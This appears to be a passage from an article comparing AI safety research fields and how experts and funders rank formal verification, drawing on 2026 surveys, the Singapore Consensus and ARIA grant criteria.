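| Interpretability | A complete explanation of networks | Monitors that read internal activity | Not reliable enough as the primary defence |
| Scalable oversight | Reliable supervision of stronger AI | Ways to check weaker AI and human work | Loses value as models improve |
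| Governance | Binding limits on dangerous AI | Reports, audits and prepared laws | Needs governments willing to act |

On present evidence, if each field fell short of its main goal, interpretability would still do the most to reduce near-term danger from AI, because its tools already monitor deployed models. Provable safety research would stay useful for longer. A funder who expects the greatest danger in ten years might therefore reasonably rank the two fields differently from one who expects it in two.

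### How experts and funders rank the work

Experts seem to rate proof more highly when its purpose is narrow. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank work on AI security. Respondents placed formal verification of security properties ninth by importance. Here the term means provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorised exfiltration, not proof that an AI is safe in general. Formal verification of AI systems ranked much lower in the broader survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two surveys used different lists and questions, so their ranks aren't directly comparable.

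Important research isn't always a good use of money. Gekker and colleagues' participants did not rank formal verification among the six most cost-effective areas. They ranked information and incident sharing second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. A framework for managing the risks of AI agents came tenth for importance, just below formal verification, but fourth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors have commercial interests in its recommendations, and one co-founded a company whose products are closely related to the work on formal verification. Independent reviewers did examine the study for bias.

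*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a less competitive view, treating specifying, validating, building and verifying a system as parts of one engineering process, alongside monitoring and control. Verification in engineering can include tests as well as proofs, so this is not an endorsement of guaranteed safe AI. According to the document, existing methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. That is a reason to fund putting known safeguards into use before looking for stronger ones.

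Grant criteria show what a funder will accept as success. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), ARIA's cybersecurity call is for production-ready, security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. Keystone, one of the projects ARIA chose, aims to prove that fast software for running language models is correct. Such software saves work by reusing earlier calculations and handling many users' requests together, and an error in either could change a model's output. The proof would cover how the software runs the model but not whether the model's answers are safe, so someone who agrees with Hatfield-Dodds could still support the project.
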